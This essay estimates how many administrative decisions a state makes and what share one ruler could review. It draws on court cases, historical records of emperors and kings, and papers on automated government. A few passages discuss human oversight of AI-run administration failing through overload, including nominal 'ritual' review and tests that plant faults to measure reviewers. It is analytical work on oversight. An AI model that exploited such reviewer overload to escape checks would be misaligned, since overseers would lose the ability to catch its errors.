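# How many decisions an automated state makes, and how many one ruler could review

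## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

Governments do most of their work through small decisions about particular people and firms. An office grants a building permit, a computer system pays a pension, a police officer issues a fine, a ministry awards a contract. Each decision is made under the authority of a minister, a president or a monarch, who almost never hears of it. The number of such decisions a state makes in a year can be roughly estimated, and so can the number that the person at the top could check. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of these decisions that one person could inspect.

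That share matters most where one person rules alone. In a state with independent courts, auditors and an opposition, many people besides the head of government have the right to look for mistakes and the standing to get them corrected. A sole ruler may hold every formal power and still see almost nothing of what his officials do with it. The share of decisions he can check is one measure of the gap between the power he holds and what he knows about its use.

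In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill discussed the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He granted the good despot for the sake of argument, but pointed out that the despot would also have to be "all-seeing". He would need correct, detailed information about every branch of administration in every district, and would have to supervise all of it in the same twenty-four hours a day that a labourer has. Otherwise, he would need to be able to pick out honest and able officials, as well as the few people who could be trusted to supervise them without being supervised themselves. Mill did not calculate how much one ruler could supervise. He considered this the lesser objection and spent most of the chapter on how such a government affects the people who live under it.

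English judges met the same problem in ordinary administration. In 1943 the owners of a requisitioned factory, Carltona Ltd, argued that the commissioners named in the regulations should have made the order personally. Lord Greene rejected the argument, saying that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them" and that there had no doubt been thousands of requisitions already (quoted by Lord Kerr in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)*, 2020). Under the resulting Carltona principle, a responsible official can generally exercise a minister's power on the minister's behalf, so a decision can legally be the minister's own even if the minister has never seen it.

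Economists have a vocabulary for this gap. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) each look into a set of possible projects. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost in time and effort that rises with E; the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed one does best to approve whatever an informed agent proposes, which is worth only αB to her on average, where α runs up to 1 and measures how well the agent's favourite project serves her. Her expected payoff is therefore

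E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of informing herself.

As E shrinks, the first term disappears and the result depends on α, the degree to which the subordinate happens to want what she wants. She can still overrule him, but has no basis for doing so. Aghion and Tirole describe overload as a standard way to end up in this position. A principal with formal authority over too many activities approves many projects she would have rejected had she known more. They remark in passing that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. The model concerns one project at a time, so applying it to a whole state is a stretch, but the share of decisions a ruler can check is a reasonable proxy for the average E across everything done in the ruler's name. Losing control also has a benefit. In the model, subordinates show more initiative when they expect the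 boss to leave them alone, and in a sense a well-designed organisation is always somewhat overloaded.

Automation has revived the question. An AI-run administration is a government in which AI systems make and carry out most individual decisions without a human deciding each one. The number of decisions it makes no longer depends on how many clerks the state can pay. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, already lists one danger of running many AI agents together as oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

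### Principal, decision, review

The principal is the person in whose name others make decisions and whose job is to control them, here a single ruler. An administrative decision is an act by a public body, or by a system it runs, that settles something for a particular person, firm or case. A statute is not an administrative decision, because it settles things for everybody.

Reviewing a decision means examining it and its grounds closely enough to have a real chance of finding a mistake. That chance depends on how long the reviewer looks, so any claim about review needs a stated depth. Four depths cover the useful range: a 5-second glance, one minute with a summary, ten minutes with the file, and two hours deciding the case afresh. A glance might catch a payment with three extra zeros, but it will not reveal that an official misread a medical report.

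*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), a paper about programmers approving code written by AI agents, sets a much stricter standard. It defines a person as having the capacity to answer for a decision only if he can reconstruct, in the time available, what went into it, what happened to those inputs and how the result could go wrong. Reading a summary of the decision is rarely enough to meet that standard, and a glance never is.

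Nominal review is approval by someone who lacks the time or the information to find an error. Romanchuk and Bondar call it ritual review and observe that it leaves the same approval record as real review. This makes real reviews hard to count, because the log doesn't show whether an official spent an hour on a case or a second.

Some outside test is therefore needed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that generative models build, defend and test, proposes several. One compares the time a reviewer has with the time a competent person needs. Another is to plant known faults among the proposals and count how many the reviewer catches. Under the bluntest, somebody who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing it. The error rate has to be measured independently, because otherwise a perfect record of approvals could equally mean that the proposals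 were all good.

### The throughput condition

The formula comes from Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a study of what happens to patent offices, courts and scientific journals when AI lets people submit far more than before. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the reviewer's time per item at the required depth, and C the total reviewing time available in that period. Real review of everything is possible only if

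V × L ≤ C.

When the left side is larger, the fraction C ÷ (V × L) falls below one. This fraction is the coverage: the share of decisions that the reviewer can check at the stated depth. (Where it comes out above one, the reviewer can check everything and has time to spare.)

If a town issues 1,000 permits a year and its ruler spends ten minutes on each file, he needs 10,000 minutes, or about 17 ten-hour days. On a punishing schedule of ten hours a day, 300 days a year, he has 180,000 minutes, so he can review every file. In a province that issues 100,000 permits a year, the files would take a million minutes, and the same schedule would cover only 18% of them. He could cover every permit in 100,000 minutes by reading a one-minute summary of each, but he would no longer read the files and would depend on whoever wrote the summaries.

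Naito describes the same choice in general terms. Past the limit, the reviewer must either skip some items or review each one less thoroughly, and both reduce the chance of catching an error, d. If a proportion p of decisions are wrong, the reviewer finds V × p × d of them and misses V × p × (1 − d). Suppose 2% of the province's permits are wrong and the ruler spots every error in the 18,000 files he opens. He finds 360 errors and misses 1,640. If the number of permits doubles and he still reads 18,000 files, he still finds 360 errors but misses 3,640. He could not tell from the number of errors he finds that the number he misses has more than doubled.

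Naito cites research on patent examiners as evidence that having less time worsens review. When a promotion cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid.

Naito's inequality was built for patent offices, so it may not fully apply to a ruler. He calls it an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutions, and he limits his argument to fields where anybody may submit, so that nothing ties the volume of work to the time available for checking it. That condition holds only partly for a government, which controls much of its own caseload. But Naito uses the condition in his model of growth, to support his claim that overload will persist and get worse. The inequality alone is close to plain arithmetic, since work that needs a million minutes does not fit into 180,000. Whether anyone can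 estimate L and C well remains uncertain. The ruler is the easier case in one respect, because he cannot raise C by hiring examiners, as a patent office can.

L also varies a good deal from item to item. Naito contrasts a patent application that has three claims and a ten-page description with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references, yet each counts as one item. Coverage calculated from an average L equals the share of decisions checked only if the ruler reads a typical mix. He would review more decisions if he picked thin files and fewer if he picked hard ones.

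Romanchuk and Bondar make nearly the same comparison in a different way. They compare the rate at which decisions arrive with the rate at which a person can verify them, and they draw a harsher conclusion. They argue that beyond some multiple of the reviewer's capacity, review stops working altogether instead of getting gradually worse, because the time per decision drops below the minimum needed to understand it. They offer no data and say they don't need any. Their conclusion follows fairly directly if the reviewer must individually approve every decision, which is one of their stated assumptions. A ruler who doesn't have to do that can read 18,000 files properly and leave the other 82,000 unreviewed.

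### Receiving, signing and reviewing

Archives and statute books mostly record what reached a ruler and what he signed. Neither figure reliably counts what he examined, because he could easily receive or sign a document without examining it.

The US Constitution treats approving a bill and signing it as separate steps. Congress presents a bill to the President, and if he approves it, he signs it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that he need not sign it by hand. He may direct a subordinate to put his signature on the bill, for instance with an autopen, a machine that reproduces it. The opinion traces this rule through centuries of common law, back to a 1632 case in which one seal, affixed with the consent of all the officers of a royal forest, was as good as a seal from each. It emphasizes that it is not suggesting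 the President may delegate the decision to approve the bill. On this view, a signature proves very little about who read the document, and this applies to administrative decisions as well as bills.

Adams shows the opposite failure, in which the order was properly signed but the required consideration was missing. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation let a junior minister sign such orders, but one could be made only if it appeared to the Secretary of State that the person was involved in terrorism. Both sides accepted that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had not considered the case. The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports that the court held the order invalid and the detention therefore unlawful. The order would have satisfied the same law if Whitelaw had studied the file and left the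 signing to the junior minister.

The judges also applied a rough version of the V × L ≤ C test. In an earlier case about life sentences, the Court of Appeal had accepted that a Home Secretary could pass the work to junior ministers because considering every case, of which there were 274 in 1990, was a substantial burden. The UK Supreme Court found no evidence of such a burden for detention orders, and noted that Merlyn Rees, Whitelaw's successor but one, had considered every order himself. At two hours each, 274 cases would take 548 hours, or about 55 ten-hour days. One person could do that, but would have little time for other work for about two months.

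The number of papers a ruler received is at best an upper limit on how many he reviewed, and often far above the actual number. The number he signed may be lower than the number he reviewed, since he may have examined cases that others signed.

### Inspection is not control

Coverage is how much a ruler can inspect, and control is whether things go the way he wants. Either can exist without the other. For example, a ruler could carefully read every demolition order a week after the buildings came down, too late to stop any of the demolitions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore counts oversight as effective only if the reviewer can stop an action before its consequences arrive and someone has tested the means of stopping it.

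Whether low coverage means that a ruler has lost control also depends on matters the formula leaves out, such as what his officials want and what they expect to happen if he catches them. A forum essay, *Rubber stamp errors*, distinguishes two kinds of principal who never refuse anything. One is powerless because the agent has in fact taken over. The other is powerful because the agent knows the principal can refuse, and so never proposes anything he would dislike. The two look the same from outside, and coverage might be close to zero for both.

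The estimate needs three quantities. V is the number of decisions the state makes in a year, L is the number of minutes a person needs to review one decision at a chosen depth, and C is the number of minutes a year one person can spend on review. C divided by V × L gives the share of decisions one ruler could review. V depends on what counts as one decision. If a single benefit claim contains a dozen separate rulings on income, rent and health, counting rulings instead of claims makes V twelve times as large. The United Kingdom is not ruled by one person, but it supplies many of the modern counts because its public bodies have recorded their dealings with the public in unusual detail.

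## Choosing what counts as one decision

Suppose a couple with one child apply for help with their rent, and the benefits office later sends them a letter granting it. The office has made one, three, four or twenty-five decisions, depending on the unit used to count them. On one view it made none, and only applied a decision that a minister had made the year before. These figures are invented, but anyone counting real decisions has to choose among the same five units: the document, the matter, the person affected, the task and the rule.

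### One benefit claim, counted five ways

The office sent one letter, so counting documents gives one decision. Documents are the easiest unit to count, because offices number them and archives keep them. But a letter may contain several decisions, or none if it is only a reminder.

This letter settles four matters. The family qualifies, it will get a certain amount each week, the payments run from the day it applied, and the office will hold back a little each week to recover an old overpayment. The office could be right about three and wrong about the fourth. Officials in Ming China made the same distinction when they counted memorials (written reports to the emperor) separately from the matters in them.

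Three people live on the money, so counting the people affected gives three. Including the landlord, whose rent now arrives on time, makes it four, and there is no obvious place to stop counting.

Before the letter could go out, a person or a machine had to confirm who the parents were, check the tenancy, add up their wages and look for savings, say 25 tasks in all. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues use tasks to judge how much of the British government's routine work machines could take over, and they treat any service that needs an official decision as a set of tasks. Their total of about a billion a year is a count of transactions, which are exchanges between a user and a public body that leave a digital record. One service can involve several transactions, so a family that applies, sends in payslips and gets paid might add three to that total while receiving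 one letter.

Finally, the weekly amount came from a table of rates that a minister signed for the whole country. If a million families like this one apply in a year, the totals look like this:

| Unit | This claim | A million such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 1 | 1 million |
| Matter | 4 | 4 million |
| Person affected | 3 | 3 million |
| Task | 25 | 25 million |
| Rule | shares one with every other claim | 1 |

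The largest total is 25 million times the smallest. Even without the rule, the choice of unit can change the total 25-fold.

A bill before the Australian Senate in August 2026 shows how one rule can settle many cases. It concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support according to individual plans. The Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that the minister could reduce funding for certain types of support in those plans through one instrument, called a support determination. People who need continuous 24-hour care could then apply, within 90 days of the determination applying to them, to have their plans varied. The determination applies to a whole class of people, so it isn't an administrative decision and doesn't add to V, the yearly number of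 decisions, but each ruling on a request for a variation does. A ruler who reviewed only individual decisions would therefore see the requests for exceptions but not review the funding cut that led to them.

### Review time must use the same unit

Counting decisions in smaller units raises V, but it should also lower L, the time needed to review one item. If reading the file behind each letter takes ten minutes, a million letters take 10 million minutes, and a ruler with 180,000 minutes a year can check 1.8% of them. If each letter contains four matters that take two and a half minutes each, the 4 million matters also take 10 million minutes, and he can still check 1.8% of them.

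Counting decisions in one unit and timing their review in another gives the wrong coverage. For example, counting 25 million tasks and allowing ten minutes for each gives 250 million minutes of review and a coverage of 0.07%, which is 25 times too low. A large total is therefore weak evidence of lost control unless we also know how long one item takes to check.

Splitting isn't quite neutral in practice. A reviewer who checks only the overpayment still has to open the file and work out who the family is, so four matters from four files take longer than four from one. Rules are a bigger exception. Two hours spent on the table of rates would check the rate behind a million payments, but the ruler would still need the files to find out whether the offices applied the table correctly.

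### Courts and legislatures disagree about the unit

Judges have had to decide whether computer output counted as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, a taxpayer owed about A$1,157,000, including some A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official in Hobart keyed details into a template, and a computer produced and sent a letter without the official reading it. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as including interest. Relying on the letter, the taxpayer borrowed from his bank and paid in full and on time. The office later told him the letter had been a mistake and he owed more interest. About A$318,000 depended on whether the letter was a decision to waive the interest.

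Two of the three judges held that the letter wasn't a decision to waive interest. They agreed that its natural reading favoured the taxpayer, but said that such a decision requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act. In their view, the official had decided only to give the taxpayer time to pay and had reached no conclusion about the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He thought an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter because the official who sent it had meant something else. The High Court refused leave to appeal in October 2018, so the majority's ruling stands (The Tax Institute, 2018).

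A count of documents gives one on either view. A count of matters gives one under the majority's test, the time to pay, and two under Kerr's, because the letter settled the interest as well. (Kerr himself regarded the two as parts of a single conclusion, so he might have objected to this way of counting.)

The difference is far greater for an AI-run administration. Taken literally, the majority's test would make its V zero, because no human reaches a conclusion about any individual case. The majority probably didn't intend this. They called the circumstances "quite unusual" and accepted that their general description of a decision might not suit every issue. Kerr replied that government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and that some statutes expressly let a computer's decision stand as the agency's own. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated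 decision making by government* identifies 46 instances of Australian primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. A strictly legal count could therefore include a machine's refusal under one Act and leave out an identical refusal under another.

The NDIS bill would bring in more of them. Barlow, in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, reports that the bill expressly permits automation even where the law calls for a discretion, an evaluative judgement or a state of mind. A state of mind is almost exactly what the majority in Pintarich found missing. The Australian Department of Health's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026) gives a milder description, referring to "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments.

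Another amendment to the bill would treat a request to reassess somebody's plan as refused if the agency hadn't decided within 90 days whether to do so. The person could then seek a review, even if nobody had reached a conclusion or sent a letter. A count of documents could therefore miss thousands of these refusals.

One act can also settle two applications. The judges in Pintarich discuss an earlier case in which two organisers applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. When the local council granted one application, it also decided to refuse the other, whether or not anyone had considered the refusal.

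### A score that settles the outcome

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to determine where in a chain of two organisations a decision was made. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the underlying data, it told her only her score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

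Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, people generally have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges refused to treat the score as only a preparatory step, because the agency would then have escaped the rules on automated decisions, and the lender generally couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

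A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) calls it less clear that a score can be considered a decision, and notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The same score counts as a decision if the bank nearly always follows it, but may not if the bank makes up its own mind, so SCHUFA's records alone are not enough to count such decisions.

The ruling could also lead to double counting. A refused loan used to look like one decision, made by the bank. Now the score may be a decision too, and the Court didn't rule out that the refusal is also one. Counting both is harmless when the purpose is to protect the applicant, but it would inflate V, because one person has received one refusal. It is better to count the refusal once and attribute it to whichever step determined it. If a benefits officer follows a fraud score in 99 cases out of 100, the scoring system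 is probably making the decisions and his signature adds nothing to V. But he might also agree so often because the scores are good, so the agreement rate alone doesn't prove this. The judgment doesn't directly cover a score that an office calculates for its own use, because the Court's argument about a legal gap depended on there being two separate organisations.

A new Australian duty covers similar steps. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decision that a computer program makes, or for which it does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision. *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, gives two spreadsheet examples. The duty applies to a formula that scores callers to a domestic violence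 hotline, and so largely determines whom staff attend to first, but not to one that only works out a caller's age from a date of birth. In a harder example, which the regulator left open for consultation, a chatbot summarises applications for aged care and recommends who is eligible, but staff always make the final decision.

Australia still has no single definition of a decision. The OAIC points out that the Administrative Review Tribunal Act defines a decision to include "doing or refusing to do any other act or thing", whereas in judicial review a decision generally has to be final or operative. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, and Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, introduced in September 2026, would create a mandatory one. Outsiders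 also can't always tell which agencies to include in a count. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed in the information they must publish that they automated decisions, and for 74% the reviewers couldn't tell whether they did.

### Weighting by stakes

A parking fine and a year's detention each add one to V. A ruler who reviewed every detention and ignored every fine would have very low coverage, even though he had reviewed the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

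A simple correction is to weight each decision by the number of days the person would lose if it were wrong, counting days of income for a fine or a refused benefit and days of liberty for a detention. Weighted coverage is then the total weight of the decisions the ruler reviews divided by the total weight of all decisions.

An invented town issues 10,000 fines worth a day's income each, refuses 500 people a benefit worth 30 days' income, and detains 20 people for a year. These 10,520 decisions have a total weight, in days, of 10,000 + 15,000 + 7,300 = 32,300. If the ruler decides the 20 detentions afresh, at two hours each, he spends 40 hours and covers 0.2% of the decisions but 23% of the weight. If he also spends ten minutes on each refused benefit, he needs another 83 hours, and his coverage rises to 5% of the decisions and 69% of the weight.

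The weakness of this calculation is that its result depends on how different harms are weighted. It treats a day in a cell as no worse than a day without pay. If a day in a cell is ten times worse, the detentions weigh 73,000, and reviewing them alone covers 74% of the total weight instead of 23%, even though the ruler does the same work. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and if his officials choose it, they can make his coverage look as good as they like.

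Averages by type of decision also hide who is affected. The OAIC notes that a decision may have a greater effect on a child or a vulnerable person than on other people. Similarly, one family may cover a refused benefit from savings while another loses its home. Weighting can also lead the ruler to overlook small mistakes that repeat. If a faulty camera produced all 10,000 fines, together they would outweigh the detentions, but no single fine would have enough weight for him to review it.

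Data protection law uses a cruder scale, on which a decision either significantly affects somebody or falls outside the rules. This avoids having to decide how many refused benefits equal a year in prison, but it treats the two alike. The safest course is to publish the unweighted count, broken down by type, next to any weighted figure, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Which unit suits which question

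The matter is the best default unit for V, because it is the smallest thing that can be right or wrong for a particular person, firm or case. If only letters or transactions have been counted, someone can read a hundred of them, find the average number of matters in each, and convert the total. Refusals by silence have to be added separately. Documents are the right unit for measuring how much paper reached a ruler's desk, persons affected for measuring how many people live with the results, and tasks for questions about staff and computing costs.

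Rules belong in a separate list, with the number of cases each one settles. The choice lies in the case if a person or machine could have reached a different result on the same facts, and in the rule if not. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns those preparing Australian bills that Senate committees look for a related fault, automated systems that inflexibly apply preset criteria where each case deserves a judgement on its merits. In such a system, the ruler learns more about the choices made in his name by reading the criteria than by reading another hundred files.

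An AI agent, a program that carries out a job through many steps of its own, may log hundreds of steps for each claim. These steps shouldn't count as decisions by default. The judges in Pintarich quote an established test under which a conclusion reached as "a step along the way" to a final decision ordinarily can't be reviewed separately. There is also a practical reason not to count them, since a software update could double the number of logged steps without affecting any more people.

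A step should count separately when it settles something for somebody by itself. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to process the family's rent claim, and at one of them it suspends their existing payments for three weeks while it checks their wages. The suspension is a decision even if the agent later grants the claim in full, because the family went three weeks without the money. Suppose the agent also sends a fraud score to the tax office, which nearly always acts on such scores. Any resulting penalty counts once, at the tax office, but the record should attribute it to the agent. The remaining steps add nothing to V, but they may add a good deal to L, since a reviewer who wants to know why the agent suspended the payments has to read the steps that led to it.

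## Counting what past rulers read and signed

Nobody in earlier centuries counted the decisions a ruler had checked, so historians have to work from records that clerks kept for other reasons, such as finding a petition again or accounting for sealing wax. They then have to ask how much of the paperwork the ruler himself examined.

### What the records count

A register is usually the best source. Clerks entered documents in it as they came in or went out, so a complete register gives a real total for a period. It leaves out business that people settled by talking, and an entry proves only that a paper reached the office. A paper addressed to a ruler may not even have reached his office. In Egypt under the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled from Alexandria, people addressed petitions to the king. According to Trismegistos, a database of ancient texts, they handed them to the strategos,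 the official in charge of a district. He usually wrote an order underneath telling a local official to reconcile the two sides. A count of petitions addressed to the king would therefore include cases he never heard about.

Where no register survives, historians count the papers themselves, and the total depends heavily on which ones happen to remain. Trismegistos describes an official archive of 33 petitions from Euhemeria, an Egyptian village, dating from AD 28 to 42, a little over two a year. About 70% of them went to the district's police chief and 15% to the strategos. The people who found them were probably digging up the ruins for fertiliser. The surviving petitions may be only those that the diggers missed or the dealers bought, so historians can infer almost nothing from the total about how often the villagers complained.

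Court diaries and chronicles record how a ruler spent his hours better than they record the papers he handled. *Perpetual Happiness*, a biography of the Yongle emperor of Ming China, reconstructs his day on 23 February 1423. He rose before dawn, held a shortened audience, travelled to the southern suburb to sacrifice to heaven, and returned well past ten. Two physicians examined him, and he drank a herbal tea and napped. After lunch he held his midday audience and then heard from his ministries. Officials told him that the state employed a little over 1,500 officials in the capital, 600 in Nanjing and about 22,000 in the provinces, and he approved a list of promotions and awards. The minister of revenue admitted that he was still using old population figures.

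The day was unusual because the sacrifice was one of the thirteen most important in the Ming calendar. On an ordinary day, the morning audience would have been longer, and Yongle would also have held an evening audience, which he cancelled this time. Ten hours of uninterrupted reading would have been hard to find on either kind of day.

Michael Clanchy, in *From Memory to Written Record* (1979), estimated the growth in the English royal chancery's output from the weight of the wax it bought for sealing documents. Wax use rose from 3.63 pounds a week in the late 1220s to 31.90 pounds in the late 1260s, almost nine times as much. This is good evidence that the king's clerks sealed far more documents. It can't give an exact number, because seals differ in size, and it doesn't show how much Henry III read, because the clerks did the sealing.

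The oldest famous figure for a ruler's paperwork is a weight. In Sima Qian's *Records of the Grand Historian*, two men complain that the First Emperor of Qin decided everything himself, great or small. They say he weighed his documents by the *shi*, about 30 kilograms, and did not rest until he had met his quota for each day and night. Officials wrote on strips of bamboo and wood, so a *shi* of documents held much less text than the same weight of paper would.

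Converting the weight into text requires guessing how much a strip weighed and how many characters it carried. If a strip weighed 4 grams and carried 30 characters, the daily load was 7,500 strips and 225,000 characters, or 375 characters a minute for ten hours, which is faster than most people read modern Chinese. If many of the documents were thicker and only partly filled, say 8 grams and 15 characters, the load falls to about 56,000 characters, or 94 a minute, which a diligent man could manage. We can't tell from the passage which estimate is closer, or how many separate matters the strips contained. The two speakers also weren't neutral. The emperor had employed them to find an elixir of immortality, and they were explaining to each other why a man so greedy for power didn't deserve one, shortly before they ran away. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced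 Qin.

### Eight days in 1384

The most quoted count is for the Hongwu emperor, Yongle's father and the founder of the Ming dynasty, who had arranged for the paperwork to come to him. *廢除中書省後「彼此頡頏」的外廷與內府*, a Chinese study of how the Ming central offices checked one another, describes how he did this. In 1378, after setting up an office to handle communications with the throne, Hongwu told the six ministries to stop reporting through the Secretariat, which had coordinated them. In 1380 he abolished the Secretariat and the post of chancellor. The ministries then answered directly to him, and no official stood above them to settle their disagreements.

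The wiki Samurai Archives has given two accounts of how much paperwork the Hongwu emperor then handled. In one edit of its page on him, he reviewed more than 1,600 petitions on nearly 3,400 matters in eight days. In another, he handled 1,660 memorials on 3,391 matters in ten days. The two edits cite different history textbooks. The wiki is a weak authority, since the first edit also has Hongwu abolishing the Grand Secretariat, which developed only after he had abolished its predecessor.

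The Ming Veritable Records, the official chronicle that the court compiled for each reign, show that the period was eight days. The entry for the ninth month of 1384 includes a report by Zhang Wenfu, one of the supervising secretaries who checked documents passing between the throne and the ministries. He reported that from the 14th to the 21st of the month, offices inside and outside the capital had submitted 1,660 memorials dealing with 3,391 matters. The ten-day figure is a mistake, perhaps made by someone who assumed that the count covered one of the ten-day weeks of the Chinese calendar.

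Zhang counted what the offices sent and did not claim that the emperor had read it. The verbs "reviewed" and "handled" come from later retellings. In the same entry, Hongwu replied that he dared not shrink from the work, but asked how one man with so much to do could attend thoroughly to every item. He warned that if something went wrong, the harm could reach the whole empire, and he told his officials to be diligent in their own posts. He seems to have taken the number as a sign that he had too much to do, though modern writers use it to show how hard he worked.

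The entry comes from a chronicle that NUS's *Hong-wu*, a page in the National University of Singapore's database of these chronicles, dates to 1418, 34 years after the event. The historian 郭 explains in *略論《大明太祖皇帝御製集》及其史料價值*, a study of Hongwu's collected writings, that officials first compiled the chronicle under Hongwu's grandson. Yongle, who had taken the throne from that grandson by force, then had it revised twice to hide the usurpation. Yongle's claim to the throne did not depend on how many memorials arrived one autumn, so the revisers had little reason to invent the figure. They may have had some reason to keep it, because it made the founder look conscientious. The unrounded totals and exact dates suggest that Zhang took them from a register.

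The totals over eight days averaged about 207 memorials and 424 matters a day. A ten-hour day would allow 2.9 minutes for each memorial or 85 seconds for each matter. If audiences and ceremonies took half of that time, it would allow about 87 seconds for each memorial or 42 seconds for each matter.

Working ten hours a day for eight days, Hongwu would have had 4,800 minutes. Reading all 1,660 files at ten minutes each would have taken 16,600 minutes, so he could have read at most 29% of them at that depth. Reading one-minute summaries of all of them would have taken under 28 hours, or about three and a half hours a day, which a ruler as determined as Hongwu could certainly have kept up for eight days.

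Hongwu also had help. In December 1381 he ordered scholars from the Hanlin Academy, the court's literary office, to examine and criticise the memorials that other offices submitted. A year later he appointed the first grand secretaries, scholars who advised him from the palace halls. Court secretaries in imperial China generally read memorials aloud to the emperor and had considerable influence over which ones he considered worth his time. If they read memorials aloud to Hongwu, any that took longer than three minutes would have used more than its share of his time, even if he decided immediately.

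Some of the 3,391 matters must have been trivial, but surviving examples show that an emperor could give even a minor one his full attention. In July 1382 a prefectural official, Wang Yuntao, asked Hongwu to open a government iron foundry. Hongwu answered that there was no shortage of arms and that the scheme would burden the people, then had Wang beaten and exiled. Officials who remembered this might well have hesitated to submit another memorial, so the number the emperor received depended partly on his temper.

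### Papers that only arrived

A still higher daily rate comes from Roman Egypt. The prefect, who governed the province for the emperor, travelled to a few towns each year to hold court sessions. In the papyrus P.Yale I 61, the prefect Subatianus Aquila says he received 1,804 petitions at Arsinoe, around AD 209. They arrived over about two and a half days. That is more than 700 a day, or one every 50 seconds if he spent ten hours a day on nothing else.

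The prefect clearly did not read the petitions as they came in. The papyrus is an order to display them in public so that the people concerned could copy them along with his replies. His staff had days or weeks to sort them before that, and a prefect's typical reply was one line telling the petitioner to go to the strategos or another local official. The number is very good evidence of how many people in one district wanted the prefect's attention during his short visit, but almost no evidence of how much one person can review. Multiplying it by 365 would give a meaningless annual total, because the petitioners had saved up their grievances for the assizes.

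Philip II of Spain is a better case because the figures cover longer periods. Geoffrey Parker, in *The Grand Strategy of Philip II* (1998), counted more than 1,250 petitions that arrived for the king in March 1571, about 40 a day. Between August 1583 and December 1584 some 16,000 arrived, about 31 a day. At ten minutes each, 40 petitions take six hours and forty minutes. Philip could have read them all if petitions had been his only work, but he also dealt with reports from his councils, letters from ambassadors and generals, and, after 1580, the affairs of Portugal.

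Philip also left far more evidence of reading than most rulers. He preferred paper to conversation, and covered the margins of what he read with comments and corrections, which prove that he examined particular documents closely. In some of these notes he complained to his secretary about packets he had not had time to open. The archive does not show what proportion of his papers he reviewed carefully.

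Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary for much of the period between 1830 and 1851, often sent despatches abroad before Queen Victoria had seen the drafts. When she objected, his side could point to the amount of business. The usual figure, from the correspondence over the quarrel, is about 28,000 despatches received and sent in 1848, or 77 a day. A ten-hour day allows just under eight minutes for each. Palmerston was known for working hard and drafted many of the outgoing despatches himself, so he could have seen that many. But the figure counts the whole office's despatches, and it survives because it was useful in his defence.

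The Queen had the right to see the despatches, which went out in her government's name. Even at one minute each, reading all 28,000 would have taken her 467 hours a year. She did not ask to approve every despatch, but in a memorandum of August 1850 she asked Palmerston to state clearly what he proposed, not to alter a measure once she had approved it, and to send her drafts in time to read them.

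### Signatures without reading

Until 1833, American presidents personally signed land patents, the documents that transferred public land to a buyer. The number of patents to sign grew with land sales. An act of 2 March 1833 let the president appoint a secretary to sign them in his name, and such secretaries signed most later patents. A count of the patents bearing Andrew Jackson's name would therefore include many that he did not sign himself.

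The General Land Office, which managed the sales, recorded about 20 million acres sold in 1836, at the height of a speculative boom. If the average patent covered 80 acres, that year's sales led to about 250,000 patents, or about 833 on each of 300 working days. At ten seconds a signature, the president would have spent about two hours and nineteen minutes a day signing them if Congress had not spared him the task. He could just about have managed that, but examining each patent for even one minute would have taken him nearly fourteen hours a day.

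Nobody lost much when a secretary took over the signing, because the buyer had paid, the local land office had recorded the sale, and the president had no real choice left to make. In the terms of the rent example, the rule and the clerk's check of the purchase decided the matter, and the signature only completed the document.

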